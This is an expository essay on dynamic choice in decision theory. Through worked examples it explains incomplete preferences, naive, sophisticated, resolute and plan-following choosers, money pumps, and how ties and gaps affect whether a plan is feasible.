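# Keeping to a plan in sophisticated choice, with complete and incomplete preferences

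## What does it mean to keep to a plan, and what are incomplete preferences?

Dynamic choice is the branch of decision theory that studies people who make several choices in a row. Such a person can plan all her choices at the start. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational person, on reaching a later choice, follows her plan or decides afresh. The disagreement often matters little for someone who can rank all her options and whose ranking doesn't change, because deciding afresh tends to lead her to the choice she had planned. It matters much more for someone who cannot rank some of her options.

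In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Kay can go on a six-day beach holiday with her children or take a two-month course in oil painting, and neither is better for her than the other. A seven-day holiday would be slightly better for her than the six-day one, but it still wouldn't be better than the course.

### Trees and plans

Suppose a travel agent offers Kay the seven-day holiday today only. If she turns it down, she will choose next week between the six-day holiday and the painting course. A decision tree is a diagram of a situation like this. It shows a person's choices and any chance events in order, and its branches end in outcomes. Each point where the person chooses is a choice node. Kay's tree has two choice nodes and no chance events, and she knows the whole tree in advance.

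In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defines a plan as specifying what to choose at every choice node that a person can reach while following it. Kay therefore has three possible plans today. She can book the seven days, wait and then take the course, or wait and then take the six days. The first plan doesn't include a choice for next week, because if Kay books today, she never reaches that choice.

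Keeping to a plan means making the move it specifies when you reach that choice. If Kay waits, and next week signs up for the course as planned, she has kept to her plan, whether she signed up because she had planned to or forgot the plan and picked the course on a whim. Decision theorists argue about whether the plan should make any difference to the later choice, and if so how much.

### Ties and gaps

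Gustafsson defines every kind of preference in terms of one relation, "at least as preferred as", which gives four possibilities for any two options A and B.

| Does she like A at least as much as B? | Does she like B at least as much as A? | Her attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for A |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for B |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference (a tie) |
| No | No | Preferential gap |

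The completeness axiom of standard utility theory excludes the last row. Preferences with gaps violate it, which is why decision theorists call them incomplete.

From the outside a tie and a gap look alike, since in both cases the person prefers neither option. The usual way to tell them apart is the small-improvement test: improve one option slightly and see whether a preference appears. Suppose the painting school runs the same course on Tuesdays and on Thursdays, and Kay is indifferent between the two. A ten-dollar discount on Tuesdays then settles the matter. An extra day at the beach, by contrast, does not settle the choice between beach and course. (A sufficiently large improvement might. A gap only has to survive some small ones.)

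van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly what the test assumes. Suppose, for contradiction, that Kay is indifferent between the six-day holiday and the course. She strictly prefers seven days to six. Now add a consistency condition: anyone who strictly prefers x to y, and is indifferent between y and z, strictly prefers x to z. It follows that Kay strictly prefers the seven-day holiday to the course. She doesn't, so she was never indifferent between the six-day holiday and the course, and since she prefers neither of them, she has a gap. The test also works downwards, with a matching condition. If Kay were indifferent between the course and six days at the beach, she would have to prefer the course to five days, and if she has no such preference the indifference is again refuted.

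All of this assumes transitivity, the requirement that preferences carry over along a chain. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) argues that, without some prior reason to favour transitivity over completeness, one could instead keep completeness and describe Kay as indifferent between the course and each of the two holidays, while she still prefers the longer holiday to the shorter. This description is coherent, as van Hees and his co-authors also show, and contains no cycle of strict preferences. It does violate Suzumura consistency, a condition weaker than transitivity, which forbids any cycle of weak preferences that includes a strict one. The test therefore shows that Kay must have a gap somewhere among the three options if her preferences meet this fairly modest standard, but it cannot show this without some such assumption.

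Gustafsson avoids the dispute by including insensitivity to small changes in his definition of a gap. His reason is that the distinction between gaps and ties is useful only if it affects choice. If someone with orthodox preferences had all her ties relabelled as gaps, and nothing else about her changed, she would choose as before and be no easier to exploit. He also makes the substantive assumption that the insensitivity applies in both directions. If Kay's gap can remain when the holiday is made slightly worse, it can also remain when the course is made slightly worse.

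How much Kay wants each option therefore can't be represented by a single number. If "no preference" meant "equal utility", the course would have the same utility as both the six-day holiday and the seven-day holiday. The two holidays would then have equal utility, although Kay prefers the longer one. *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay on incomplete preferences, makes the same argument with pizza toppings.

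### Is it all right to have gaps?

Opinion is divided on whether rational preferences must be complete. The economist Robert Aumann thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory, and *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) starts from his remark. *Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, rejects the axiom both as a norm and as a description of human psychology. Gustafsson, however, argues that rationality requires completeness.

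An old defence of completeness is that people do eventually choose something. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports this defence but does not accept it. If a person's preferences are whatever their choices reveal, they are complete more or less by definition. But if a preference is a state of mind, Kay can sign up for the course without ever having ranked it above the beach. This subject requires the second notion of preference.

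Accounts differ on what counts as failing to rank two options. *Constructive Decision Theory* includes lack of time and the effort of computation among the reasons a comparison may stay unresolved. Gustafsson's account is stricter. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them, so a person who merely hasn't got round to the comparison does not yet have a gap in her preferences. Kay has a gap only if she could study both brochures for as long as she liked and still not rank either option at least as high as the other. The stricter reading is better for thinking about plans, because a chooser who merely hasn't finished comparing might do so between one node and the next. She would then have learned something about her preferences, which is a different reason for changing course.

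### What a chooser with gaps may pick

An option is maximal if the chooser strictly prefers no other available option to it. If the six-day holiday and the course are the only options, both are maximal. If the seven-day holiday is also available, the six-day holiday is no longer maximal, but the other two options are. As long as strict preferences don't form a cycle, any finite set of options contains at least one maximal option.

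Being maximal is a weaker condition than being best. A best option is one that Kay likes at least as much as every alternative, and next week she will have no such option. A rule that permitted only best options would therefore forbid everything she could choose. Most writers instead use what Gustafsson calls the Maximization Rule, which permits any maximal option. The argument for it is that whichever maximal option Kay chooses, she prefers no available alternative to it, so any objection to her choice would have to rest on something other than her preferences.

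In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal paper written for a debate about AI systems that accept being shut down, Petersen (2023) uses the philosopher Richard Bradley's distinction between permissible options, mandatory options and the option a person actually takes. If Kay takes the course, it was permissible but not mandatory, and her taking it is no evidence that she preferred it.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

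A naive chooser looks over the plans open to her at each node, picks one whose outcome she finds acceptable, and takes its first step. She does not ask whether she will go through with the rest. Today a naive Kay would accept either booking the seven days or waiting for the course, and would reject waiting for the six days. If she waits, she surveys the options again next week. By then the seven-day holiday has gone, and the six-day one is maximal. (Naivety differs from myopia, in which a person treats each choice as if it were the only one she will ever make.)

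A sophisticated chooser predicts her own later choices and considers only plans that she would carry out. She makes the prediction by backward induction, starting at the last choices in the tree and working towards the first. Rabinowicz (1995) describes this approach as foresight in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*. A plan is feasible if the chooser can expect to complete it once she starts. Kay can't predict from her preferences which option she'll take next week, so it isn't obvious whether "wait, then take the course" is feasible for her.

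A resolute chooser carries out the plan she chose at the start, even at a node where she would otherwise prefer to leave it. The philosopher Edward McClennen introduced the idea in 1990, and later writers have described it in different ways. Rabinowicz describes the resolute chooser as adjusting her preferences to fit the plan, so that she wants to follow it when the time comes. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions, and in the bluntest she still prefers to leave the plan but follows it anyway. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) calls the psychological feasibility of resolute choice a fundamental problem. It also points out that, oddly, what a resolute chooser does at a node depends on parts of the tree she can no longer reach.

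### How much the plan counts

These labels combine whether a person predicts her later choices with how much weight she gives her earlier plan when she makes them. Treating that weight separately, as a scale, is clearer. Suppose Kay waited, with a plan for what she would do the following week, and that week has now come.

| Weight of the earlier plan | If the later choice is a tie | If it is a gap | If she now strictly prefers to leave the plan |
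|---|---|---|---|
| None | May do either | May do either | Leaves |
| Settles ties | Keeps to the plan | May do either | Leaves |
| Settles ties and gaps | Keeps to the plan | Keeps to the plan | Leaves |
| Overrides preference | Keeps to the plan | Keeps to the plan | Keeps to the plan |

Sophisticated choice is compatible with each of the first three rows. If the plan carries no weight, the result is pure sophistication. Kay looks ahead, but her earlier intention gives her no reason to do anything next week. If the plan settles gaps as well as ties, the result is plan-following. A plan-follower keeps to her plan unless she has what Rabinowicz, quoted by Petersen, called "a positive reason for deviation". On the standard reading, a positive reason is a strict preference for another option still open to her, and lacking a preference for the plan is not enough. Gustafsson calls almost the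 same policy the Conservative Approach and argues against making it a requirement. Plan-following also requires the chooser to expect to behave this way. Without that expectation, Kay would have no more reason today to count on the course than a pure sophisticate has.

The bottom row is resolute choice. It leads to the same choices as plan-following if Kay's plan has a maximal outcome, her preferences stay the same and chance plays no part. She strictly prefers nothing available today to the course, and next week's options are a subset of today's, so she will never reach a node where she strictly prefers to leave the plan. The two policies can differ if her preferences change. If a week of rain makes her long for the sea, she may by next Monday strictly prefer six days at the beach to the course. She would then book the beach as a plan-follower, but go to her painting class as a resolute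 chooser.

### Money pumps and opportunism

Where a person stands on this scale matters because it may lead her to choices that harm her. The standard test for whether a pattern of preference and choice does harm is to look for a money pump, a series of choices that leaves the chooser with less than she could have kept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the classic money pump with computers. Alex prefers type A to type B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar each time he swaps a computer for one he prefers. He starts with a type C computer and 100 dollars, swaps to B, then A, then back to C, and finishes with a type C computer and 97 dollars.

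Alex's money pump is forcing, because if he considers the trades one at a time, as they come, his preferences require him to accept each one. In a non-forcing money pump, the chooser's preferences permit every step towards the loss but leave at least one optional. Kay's tree is non-forcing. She may wait today, because she doesn't prefer the seven-day holiday to the course. Next week she may book the six-day holiday, because she doesn't prefer the course to it. If she does both, she gets six days at the beach when she could have had seven, without choosing against her preferences at either point.

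Kay's loss does not depend on anyone exploiting her. Nobody could reliably make money out of her, since she would perhaps take the course half the time, and Gustafsson agrees that non-forcing pumps make poor exploitation schemes. The Encyclopedia gives a more serious case with the same structure, from the philosopher John Broome. Abraham cannot rank obeying God's command to sacrifice his son Isaac against saving Isaac's life, so he may set out for the mountain. At the foot of the mountain he still cannot rank them, so he may turn back. Turning back then is worse than never having set out, because he has already badly damaged Isaac's trust.

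Petersen uses the two kinds of money pump to define two standards. A chooser is unexploitable if she is immune to every forcing money pump, and opportunistic if she is also immune to every non-forcing one. An opportunistic chooser therefore never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. "Opportunistic" is a technical term here and does not imply bad faith.

Opportunism can be too demanding. Gustafsson describes an endless series of offers in which each trade adds a little money, but accepting all of them leaves a person worse off than when she began. Wherever she stops, she passes up a sure gain, however sensible her preferences. He therefore counts only exploitation, not missed gains, as a sign of irrational preferences. Petersen's trees are finite, so they avoid this problem, and it seems fair to require that a chooser in them never miss a sure gain.

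Kay's tree is an everyday example of the conflict discussed in Petersen's later article *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, which PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. A person with incomplete preferences can run into trouble over time even though her preferences never change. If Kay's plan to take the course settles what she does next week, despite the gap in her preferences, she can wait today without risk. If it does not, she can still protect herself by booking the seven days now, but some trees have no such safe first move. So the main question is where on the scale a chooser with gaps must stand to be opportunistic in every tree.

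## How does a sophisticated chooser tell which plans she will carry out?

Predicting your own later choices is easiest if you will have a strict preference at every choice node. Kay won't, so we start with someone who will. Decision theorists developed this method of prediction in a long debate about people who can rank all their options but have unorthodox attitudes to risk. Rabinowicz (1995) explains it with a few small decision trees in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*.

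### A plan that breaks down halfway

The chooser in these trees is called Anna. In the first tree, she begins by going up or down. An event E then happens with probability 0.11, regardless of what she does.

If she went up and E happens, she chooses between X, which is $1 million for certain, and Y, a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. If she went up and E doesn't happen, she gets nothing. If she went down, she has no second choice, and she gets $1,000,010 if E happens and $10 if it doesn't.

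| Plan | First move | If E happens | What the plan offers at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | Up | Take X | 11% chance of 1 million dollars |
| s | Up | Take Y | 10% chance of 5 million dollars |
| t | Down | No choice to make | 11% chance of 1 million dollars, plus 10 dollars for certain |

(The 10% for plan s is 0.11 multiplied by 10/11.)

Anna prefers X to Y because she would rather be sure of a million than risk ending up with nothing. At the start, however, she can't be sure of a million and will probably win nothing whatever she does. Giving up one percentage point of her chance of winning for a prize five times as large then seems worthwhile to her, so she prefers s to r. She also prefers t to r, since t offers the same as r plus ten dollars, but she still prefers s to t because ten dollars is too little to change her mind.

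Preferences like these, which the French economist Maurice Allais made famous, violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose two lotteries differ only in that one offers some chance of prize A where the other offers the same chance of prize B. According to the axiom, a person prefers the first exactly when she prefers A to B.

A person who maximises expected utility can't share Anna's ranking. Let u be such a person's utility for a sum of money, with u(0) = 0. If she prefers X to Y, then u(1 million) is greater than 10/11 × u(5 million). Multiplying both sides by 0.11 shows that 0.11 × u(1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u(5 million). She therefore also prefers r to s at the start, and she will have no reason to change course later.

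A naive Anna goes up, intending to follow s. If E happens, she chooses a certain million dollars over a gamble, and so carries out r, the plan she liked least. This is a sure loss, because she would have had ten dollars more if she had gone down at the start, whether or not E happened.

Anna has preferred X to Y from the beginning, so her tastes haven't changed. But at the start both options came with an 89% chance of getting nothing, and once E has happened that risk is gone.

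### Working backwards

A sophisticated Anna looks first at the last choice in the tree, which is between X and Y. She prefers X and trusts herself to act on her preferences, so she expects to choose it if she gets there. She therefore crosses Y off the tree and treats going up as an 11% chance of a million dollars. Then she moves back to the first choice. Going down offers the same chance plus ten dollars, so she goes down.

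This is backward induction. In a longer tree she would repeat the step, using her prediction of each later choice to predict the one before it. Rabinowicz calls a plan feasible if the chooser can make its first move and backward induction shows that every later move will be best when its turn comes. Plans r and t pass this test, but s fails at its second move. The sophisticated chooser then picks the feasible plan that offers her the most.

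The same reasoning gets Alex out of the computer money pump in the previous section, assuming the offers stop as soon as he refuses one. If he reached the last trade, he would be holding a type A computer and would pay a dollar to swap it for a C. So if he accepts the second trade, he will end up with a C and three dollars less. If he refuses it, he keeps a B and has paid only one dollar. He prefers B to C, so he will refuse. The first trade then just swaps his C for a B at a price he is happy to pay, so he accepts it and makes no further trades.

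In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz presents a modified money pump that works on a sophisticated chooser with cyclical preferences, provided the exploiter is persistent. Many philosophers had concluded that foresight protects people with such preferences from money pumps, and Rabinowicz says he argued this himself until he found the modified pump in the autumn of 1997. Gustafsson also aims to rebut this conclusion.

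Backward induction also relies on the controversial assumption that Anna trusts herself to choose rationally later and expects to keep this trust at every node in the tree. She could reach some of those nodes only by making a move that backward induction had ruled out. It seems odd for her to remain confident in her rationality after a series of such moves. Rabinowicz accepts that this is a difficulty, but it arises only in trees with longer branches than Anna's.

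A resolute Anna doesn't need any of this. She chooses s, goes up, and takes the gamble if E happens, even though she would have taken the million if she had faced the same two options without a plan. Unlike the naive and the sophisticated Anna, she gets the prospect she liked best at the start.

### Paying to lose a choice

In the second tree, going up leads to everything it led to before. Going down (plan u) now gives Anna a 10% chance of five million dollars with no later choice to make, but she pays a fee whether or not she wins. The fee is small enough that she prefers u to r.

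Backward induction again rules out s, because Anna would take the million if E happened. That leaves r and u, so she goes down and in effect pays someone to stop her from taking the million. Yet s would have won her five million in the same circumstances as u, without the fee. However things turn out, she ends up with less than s would have given her, so s strictly dominates u, the plan she picked.

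*Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent 2002) discusses the best-known story about this kind of payment. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens sing and then sail on. He has his crew tie him to the mast instead of avoiding the Sirens' coast or relying on his own strength of will. Anna pays her fee for the same reason, to bind herself to her plan. Etchart-Vincent counts such fees, including subscriptions to weight-loss clubs, as a subtle kind of money pump, since a resolute person would get the same result without paying.

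Anna can defend choosing u even though plan s dominates it, because she would not complete s if she started it. If she went up, she would end up with r, so she should compare u with r, and she prefers u. Rabinowicz argues that a chooser has no reason to regret passing over a plan that she couldn't have carried out.

This reply works if Anna may treat her later choice as a fact about the world, much as she treats the probability of E. But that choice is the only thing that could stop her from completing s. She wouldn't be ill or confused when she made it, or lacking any information she could have planned for. The resolute chooser completes s simply by taking the gamble. So the defence depends on the claim that an earlier plan gives Anna no reason to choose Y over X, an assumption McClennen rejects.

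Rabinowicz adapts a harder test for the sophisticated chooser from an example by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. In this third tree, Anna pays the fee if she goes down, but if E happens she then chooses between the gamble Y and nothing. She would obviously take the gamble, so going down again amounts to a 10% chance of five million, less the fee. Going up is the same as before, and the sophisticated Anna goes down.

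If E doesn't happen, Anna has lost the fee and would have done better to go up. If E does happen, she is about to gamble, though she would prefer the certain million that she could have taken by going up. Either way she comes to wish she had gone up, and she could have known this from the start. Her earlier reply doesn't help, because she now wishes she had followed r, and she would have completed r.

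Rabinowicz calls this embarrassing, to say the least, but thinks that she can perhaps live with it. Following McClennen, he points out that her regret needn't last. If E happens, she plays the gamble and may well win five million less the fee. She could never have won that much by going up, since she would have settled for the million. This is some comfort if E happens, but if it doesn't, she has paid a small fee for nothing.

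Sophisticated choosers with preferences like Anna's will sometimes turn down free information too. Suppose she could make a binding choice between X and Y before learning whether E had happened. She would choose Y, as she wanted to all along, so she would rather choose before learning about E and would pay a little to do so. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, argues that this is not paradoxical. Anna is turning down the information together with the chance to act on it, and she has good reason to think she would act on it in a way she now dislikes.

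### Where the policies came from

The economist Robert Strotz started the discussion in the mid-1950s with a consumer who plans her spending over time and whose tastes change. She may not notice that she won't stick to her plan. If she does notice, she can choose "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow" (quoted in Siniscalchi), which Strotz called consistent planning.

Strotz also wrote that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals". Many economists followed him in modelling the consistent planner as several selves playing a game against one another. Siniscalchi objects that this doesn't explain what consistent planning means for a single person, and he looks for signs of sophistication in her preferences among whole decision trees. On his approach, if Anna is sophisticated, she values going up in the first tree no more than she would if Y weren't there, because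 she knows she won't choose Y. But she would value going up more if X weren't there. A naive Anna would see no advantage in removing X, because she expects not to choose it.

The name "sophisticated" comes from the economist Peter Hammond, who in 1976 extended Strotz's analysis beyond consumers. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, retells his example of a man deciding whether to try an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and then stop, and he would least like to become an addict. If he starts, however, his preferences will reverse and he will want to carry on. A naive man starts and becomes an addict, while a sophisticated man sees this coming and never starts. A resolute man would start and then stop. (In this example, unlike Anna's, the man's tastes really do change.)

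Howard Raiffa brought risk into the discussion in 1968, using a version of Allais's problem. A person will draw a ball at nine o'clock from an urn that contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins a fixed prize. A white ball gives her the choice that Anna has after E. At 8.55 she says what she would choose if she drew a white ball, and at 9.05, if she has drawn one, she chooses. Raiffa thought that her two answers should agree, and that neither should depend on the prize for an orange ball. Someone who accepts both requirements can't have the usual Allais preferences.

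The economist Mark Machina replied in 1989 that the second requirement begs the question. A person with Allais preferences cares about risks she has run even when nothing came of them. Lotito reports that Machina described such a risk as gone in the sense of "consumed" rather than irrelevant.

His best-known example, which Etchart-Vincent recounts, concerns a mother with one present and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin asks for another, pointing out in effect that his mother prefers tossing a coin to just handing over the present. She refuses because he has had his chance. If she considered only what could still happen, she would have to toss again, and then again after that. Refusing takes no willpower, because what she now prefers depends on the toss she has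 already made.

McClennen gave the fullest treatment of resolute choice a year later. He used a tree shaped like Anna's first one, but with stakes from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky: 2,400 dollars for certain, or a 33/34 chance of 2,500 dollars. So early and late preferences can conflict even when the prizes are modest and similar in size.

McClennen also showed that each policy means giving up a different principle. The first principle is separability, which means that what is rational at a node depends only on what can still happen from there. The second, which Rabinowicz calls reduction to normal form, is that a plan is acceptable in a tree exactly when it would be acceptable as a single choice, made at the start and carried out by a faithful assistant or a robot. Anna would choose s for the robot to carry out. The third is that a person completes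 the plan she starts.

| Policy | Separability | Reduction to normal form | Completes the plan she starts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Accepts | Accepts | Not always |
| Sophisticated | Accepts | Rejects | Yes |
| Resolute | Rejects | Accepts | Yes |

Someone with Anna's preferences can't satisfy all three. Writers usually call the last principle dynamic consistency, but not all mean the same thing by it. For McClennen, a sophisticated chooser is dynamically consistent because she does what she set out to do. Etchart-Vincent compares what a person does in the tree with what she would do if she could settle everything at the start. By that standard the sophisticated Anna is inconsistent, because she goes down although she would have given s to the robot.

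### Wise choice

McClennen and Machina treated foresight and adjustment to a plan as rival policies. In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, Rabinowicz argues that a person can combine them, and he calls the result wise choice.

A wise chooser, like a sophisticated one, uses backward induction. At the later nodes, though, the wise Anna asks whether she prefers X to Y on the supposition that she has gone up, that she was planning to gamble, and that E has happened, whereas the sophisticated Anna asks only whether she prefers X to Y. *Between Sophistication and Resolution* (Rabinowicz 2020) describes the wise chooser's preferences here as her current preferences conditioned on hypotheses about her future choice situation. Her answer may depend on what she did earlier, what she might have done, or which plan she adopted.

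If she would still prefer the million, s is not feasible for her, and in the first tree she goes down, as the sophisticated chooser does. But setting out to gamble might make her want to gamble, much as the mother who has tossed her coin wants to abide by the result. In that case s is feasible, and she goes up and carries it out. People adjust to their plans to different degrees, so two wise choosers who rank r, s and t the same way may choose differently.

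Wise choice therefore assumes neither separability nor reduction to normal form, the two principles over which the other policies disagree. Rabinowicz rejects separability as a general requirement because a person's plans and past can properly affect what she prefers later. He rejects reduction to normal form because her plans and past may also fail to affect her later preferences, and if she ignored that possibility, she would be in the same position as the naive chooser. He also denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute, since he thinks the rationality of actions is a local matter.

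Because wise choice is this flexible, we can't use it to predict what Anna will do without knowing how much her plans affect her preferences. It also may not be a separate policy from sophisticated choice. We could include Anna's history in the outcomes, so that winning a million after abandoning a plan counts as a different outcome from winning a million without having had a plan. An ordinary sophisticated chooser who cared about that difference would then behave as a wise chooser does. Rabinowicz grants that re-describing the problem can reduce wise choice to sophisticated choice, but says that doing so has drawbacks and limits.

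### When there is no reason to deviate

Plan-following and pure sophistication lead to the same choices in all of Anna's trees. At the node after E, Anna has a positive reason to deviate because she strictly prefers X to Y. As a plan-follower, she would therefore abandon s there. She foresees this and rules out s at the start, as a pure sophisticate does. To complete s, Anna would have to override her preference, as a resolute chooser does, or come to prefer the gamble, as some wise choosers would.

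The two policies give different results if we change the first tree slightly. We replace the million, wherever it appears in the tree, with a smaller sum, chosen so that Anna is indifferent between getting it for certain and playing the gamble. Rabinowicz suggests this sum might be around six or seven hundred thousand dollars. At the start Anna still prefers s to the other plans, but if E happens she will now have no preference between taking the money and playing the gamble.

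A plan-follower who goes up intending to gamble will have no reason to do anything else, so she can expect to gamble and treat s as feasible. A pure sophisticate can't expect to gamble, because for all she knows she will take the money.

Kay's plan to wait and then take the painting course raises the same difficulty, except that she has a gap where Anna has a tie. Siniscalchi deliberately leaves ties out of his sophistication axiom and handles them with a separate axiom. Rabinowicz uses a method called splitting, which assumes that the chooser is a plan-follower. Seidenfeld does not seem to accept that assumption.

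## What happens to the plan when a later choice is a tie?

When Anna is indifferent at the last choice in a tree, backward induction shows only that she might take either option. She needs a further assumption about herself before she can evaluate the earlier choice.

Rabinowicz uses a small tree to show how much depends on that assumption. Anna can go up or down. If she goes down, she gets nothing. If she goes up, she gets nothing unless E happens (with probability 0.11, as before). If E happens, she chooses between the gamble Y, which has a 10/11 chance of five million dollars, and a sum of money she likes exactly as much as Y, say 650,000 dollars.

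| Plan | First move | If E happens | What the plan offers at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble plan | Up | Gamble | 10% chance of 5 million dollars |
| Cash plan | Up | Take the money | 11% chance of 650,000 dollars |
| Staying out | Down | No choice to make | Nothing |

After E, Anna is indifferent between her options. At the start, however, she prefers the gamble plan to the cash plan, although they differ only in that later choice. This is because she prefers a 10% chance of five million dollars to an 11% chance of one million, and an 11% chance of one million to an 11% chance of 650,000.

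The independence axiom rules this out. Anna doesn't prefer the gamble to the money, so under the axiom she shouldn't prefer an 11% chance of the gamble to an 11% chance of the money, which is what the two plans offer her.

A later tie is harmless for someone who maximises expected utility, because going up would be worth the same to her whichever option she expected to take. Anna, however, has to predict which option she will take.

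### Three ways to predict a tied choice

Rabinowicz considers three treatments of ties, which give different answers about the plans Anna can follow.

| Treatment | What Anna expects to do after E | Feasible plans that go up | What she finds acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Whatever her plan specifies | Both | Only the gamble plan |
| Randomising | Either, with equal probability | Neither | Going up and leaving the later choice open |
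| Liberalised feasibility | Either, with equal probability | Both, in a weaker sense | Both plans |

With splitting, Anna divides her problem into versions, one for each tied move. In one version she assumes that she will gamble if E happens, so going up gives her a 10% chance of five million dollars. In the other she assumes that she will accept the money, so going up gives her an 11% chance of 650,000 dollars. Each plan is feasible because she would complete it in one of the versions. She then compares the feasible plans and picks the gamble plan, which offers her the most.

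The number of versions multiplies in a larger tree, so two separate nodes with two tied moves each produce four versions. A plan is feasible if each of its later moves is best in every version in which the agent follows the plan for as long as backward induction allows.

Randomising suits someone who thinks Anna might leave her plan whenever another move is just as attractive. Looking ahead, Anna regards the tied moves as equally likely. Going up then gives her a 5% chance of five million dollars, a 5.5% chance of 650,000 dollars, and otherwise nothing. She can't expect to complete either the gamble plan or the cash plan, because she is as likely to gamble as to take the money. The only fully specified plan left is to go down and get nothing, which would be absurd to settle for. She can instead decide on an incomplete plan, to go up and then either gamble or take the money if E happens.

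The equal odds are a convention, since being indifferent between two options doesn't mean taking each half the time. But the exact odds don't affect whether either plan is feasible. As long as Anna has some real chance of making each move, she can't count on completing either plan.

Liberalised feasibility keeps this belief but relaxes the test. A plan is now weakly feasible if Anna might complete it once she starts, however the chance events turn out. Both the gamble plan and the cash plan pass. Rabinowicz values a weakly feasible plan by what Anna can expect if she starts it, including the possibility that she will leave it, because it would be a mistake to value the gamble plan as though she were sure to gamble. On this measure the two plans are worth the same, because starting either one gives her a 5% chance of five million dollars and a 5.5% chance of 650,000 dollars.

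### A positive reason to deviate

Splitting relies on a claim about how Anna behaves. In the version where she expects to gamble, her indifference can't justify that expectation. Rabinowicz justifies it by assuming that a person follows a plan she has begun unless she has a positive reason to deviate. She has no such reason as long as the moves the plan prescribes are no worse than her alternatives. So Anna will complete whichever of the two plans she adopts.

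This is the first exact statement of plan-following. The English phrase "a positive reason for deviation", which Petersen later quoted, comes from Rabinowicz's *On Seidenfeld's Criticism of Sophisticated Violations of the Independence Axiom* (1997).

A pure sophisticate can't use splitting, because her plan won't influence her choices after E. Randomising and liberalised feasibility each let her plan anyway.

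The difference can cost her money. Suppose that, for a small fee, going down now gives Anna a 10% chance of five million dollars instead of nothing, and that she would win in the same circumstances as under the gamble plan. As a plan-follower, she goes up, gambles if E happens, and pays nothing. As a pure sophisticate who randomises, she knows that if she goes up she may end up taking the money. She prefers a 10% chance of five million to that mixture, so if the fee is small enough, she goes down. She has then paid to avoid a choice between two options she would have liked equally, and whatever happens, she is poorer by the fee than if she had gone up and gambled.

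Economists who model one person as a series of selves face the same difficulty. They usually look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each self does the best she can at her own node, given what the later selves would do at theirs. Ties allow strange equilibria. Suppose that going down gives Anna ten dollars for certain plus an 11% chance of 650,000 dollars. If her later self would take the money after E, her present self does best to go down, so these two choices form an equilibrium. Yet the gamble plan would be much better for her present self and no worse for her later one. Two strangers might end up in this equilibrium, but it is odd for one person to do so when she could plan to gamble.

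Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argues that Strotz's problem of consistent planning calls for a refinement of subgame perfection, a stricter test for equilibria. He constructs one using Joseph Greenberg's theory of social situations. Rabinowicz, who had seen an earlier manuscript, describes Asheim's "revision-proof decision rule" as similar to his own treatment of tied moves. Asheim also applies his concept to groups, treating an agreement that its members would not renegotiate as the collective counterpart of a plan that one person would not revise.

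### Swapping an option for its equal

Rabinowicz worked through these treatments of ties to answer an argument that foresight cannot rescue people who violate independence. Seidenfeld began the debate in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (1988), and Rabinowicz restates the argument with the third tree from the previous section.

In that tree, Anna pays a small fee to go down because she would settle for the million if she went up. If she goes down, her choice after E is between the gamble and nothing.

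We now replace the gamble on the lower branch with 650,000 dollars, a sum chosen so that Anna is still exactly indifferent between the two once the fee is included. If she goes down and E happens, she will take the money, just as she would have taken the gamble. But going down now offers her only an 11% chance of 650,000 dollars, less the fee, while going up still offers an 11% chance of a million. So she goes up, and we have changed her first move by swapping an option at a later node for one she likes equally.

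Anna has thereby violated a principle that Seidenfeld calls dynamic substitution, which says that an acceptable plan must remain acceptable if we replace some of its moves with others that the chooser likes just as much. Seidenfeld regards this as a condition of coherence in dynamic choice. He blames the violation on Anna's disregard for independence rather than on backward induction, and concludes that a sophisticated chooser with preferences like hers is incoherent.

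Anna has a strict preference at every node in this example, both before and after the swap, so she never faces a tie and it makes no difference whether she would split or randomise. Everyone in the debate can agree that she violates dynamic substitution, but they disagree about whether she should care.

McClennen thought Seidenfeld was begging the question. Dynamic substitution closely resembles a substitution principle for chance events, under which a plan stays acceptable if we replace a lottery prize with another that the person likes equally. Anna already rejects that principle, since she prefers an 11% chance of the gamble to an 11% chance of its cash equivalent. If such swaps can matter when chance decides whether she gets the prize, it isn't clear why they should never matter when she makes the choice herself.

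### Seidenfeld's proof

Seidenfeld replied in the same year with a proof that a sophisticated chooser has to accept dynamic substitution, whether or not she accepts independence. He assumes that her preferences are stable, so that if she is indifferent between two options, she stays indifferent at later nodes. He also assumes that her choices among different sets of feasible plans all reflect one underlying ranking of plans, which he calls ordering, and that she uses backward induction to decide which plans are feasible, which he calls dynamic feasibility.

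The proof has three steps:

1. Take two plans that differ at a single node, where the chooser is indifferent between the moves they prescribe. Put both into a tree with a third plan that she likes less than either. At the node in question, both moves are acceptable. Since the plans are otherwise identical, backward induction makes both plans acceptable at the start, and the third plan is not acceptable. By ordering, she is therefore indifferent between the two plans.
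2. Indifference is transitive in an ordering, so the same result holds if we make further swaps at other nodes.
3. A chooser who goes by a single ranking can't accept one of two tied plans and reject the other. So swapping tied moves never affects whether a plan is acceptable.

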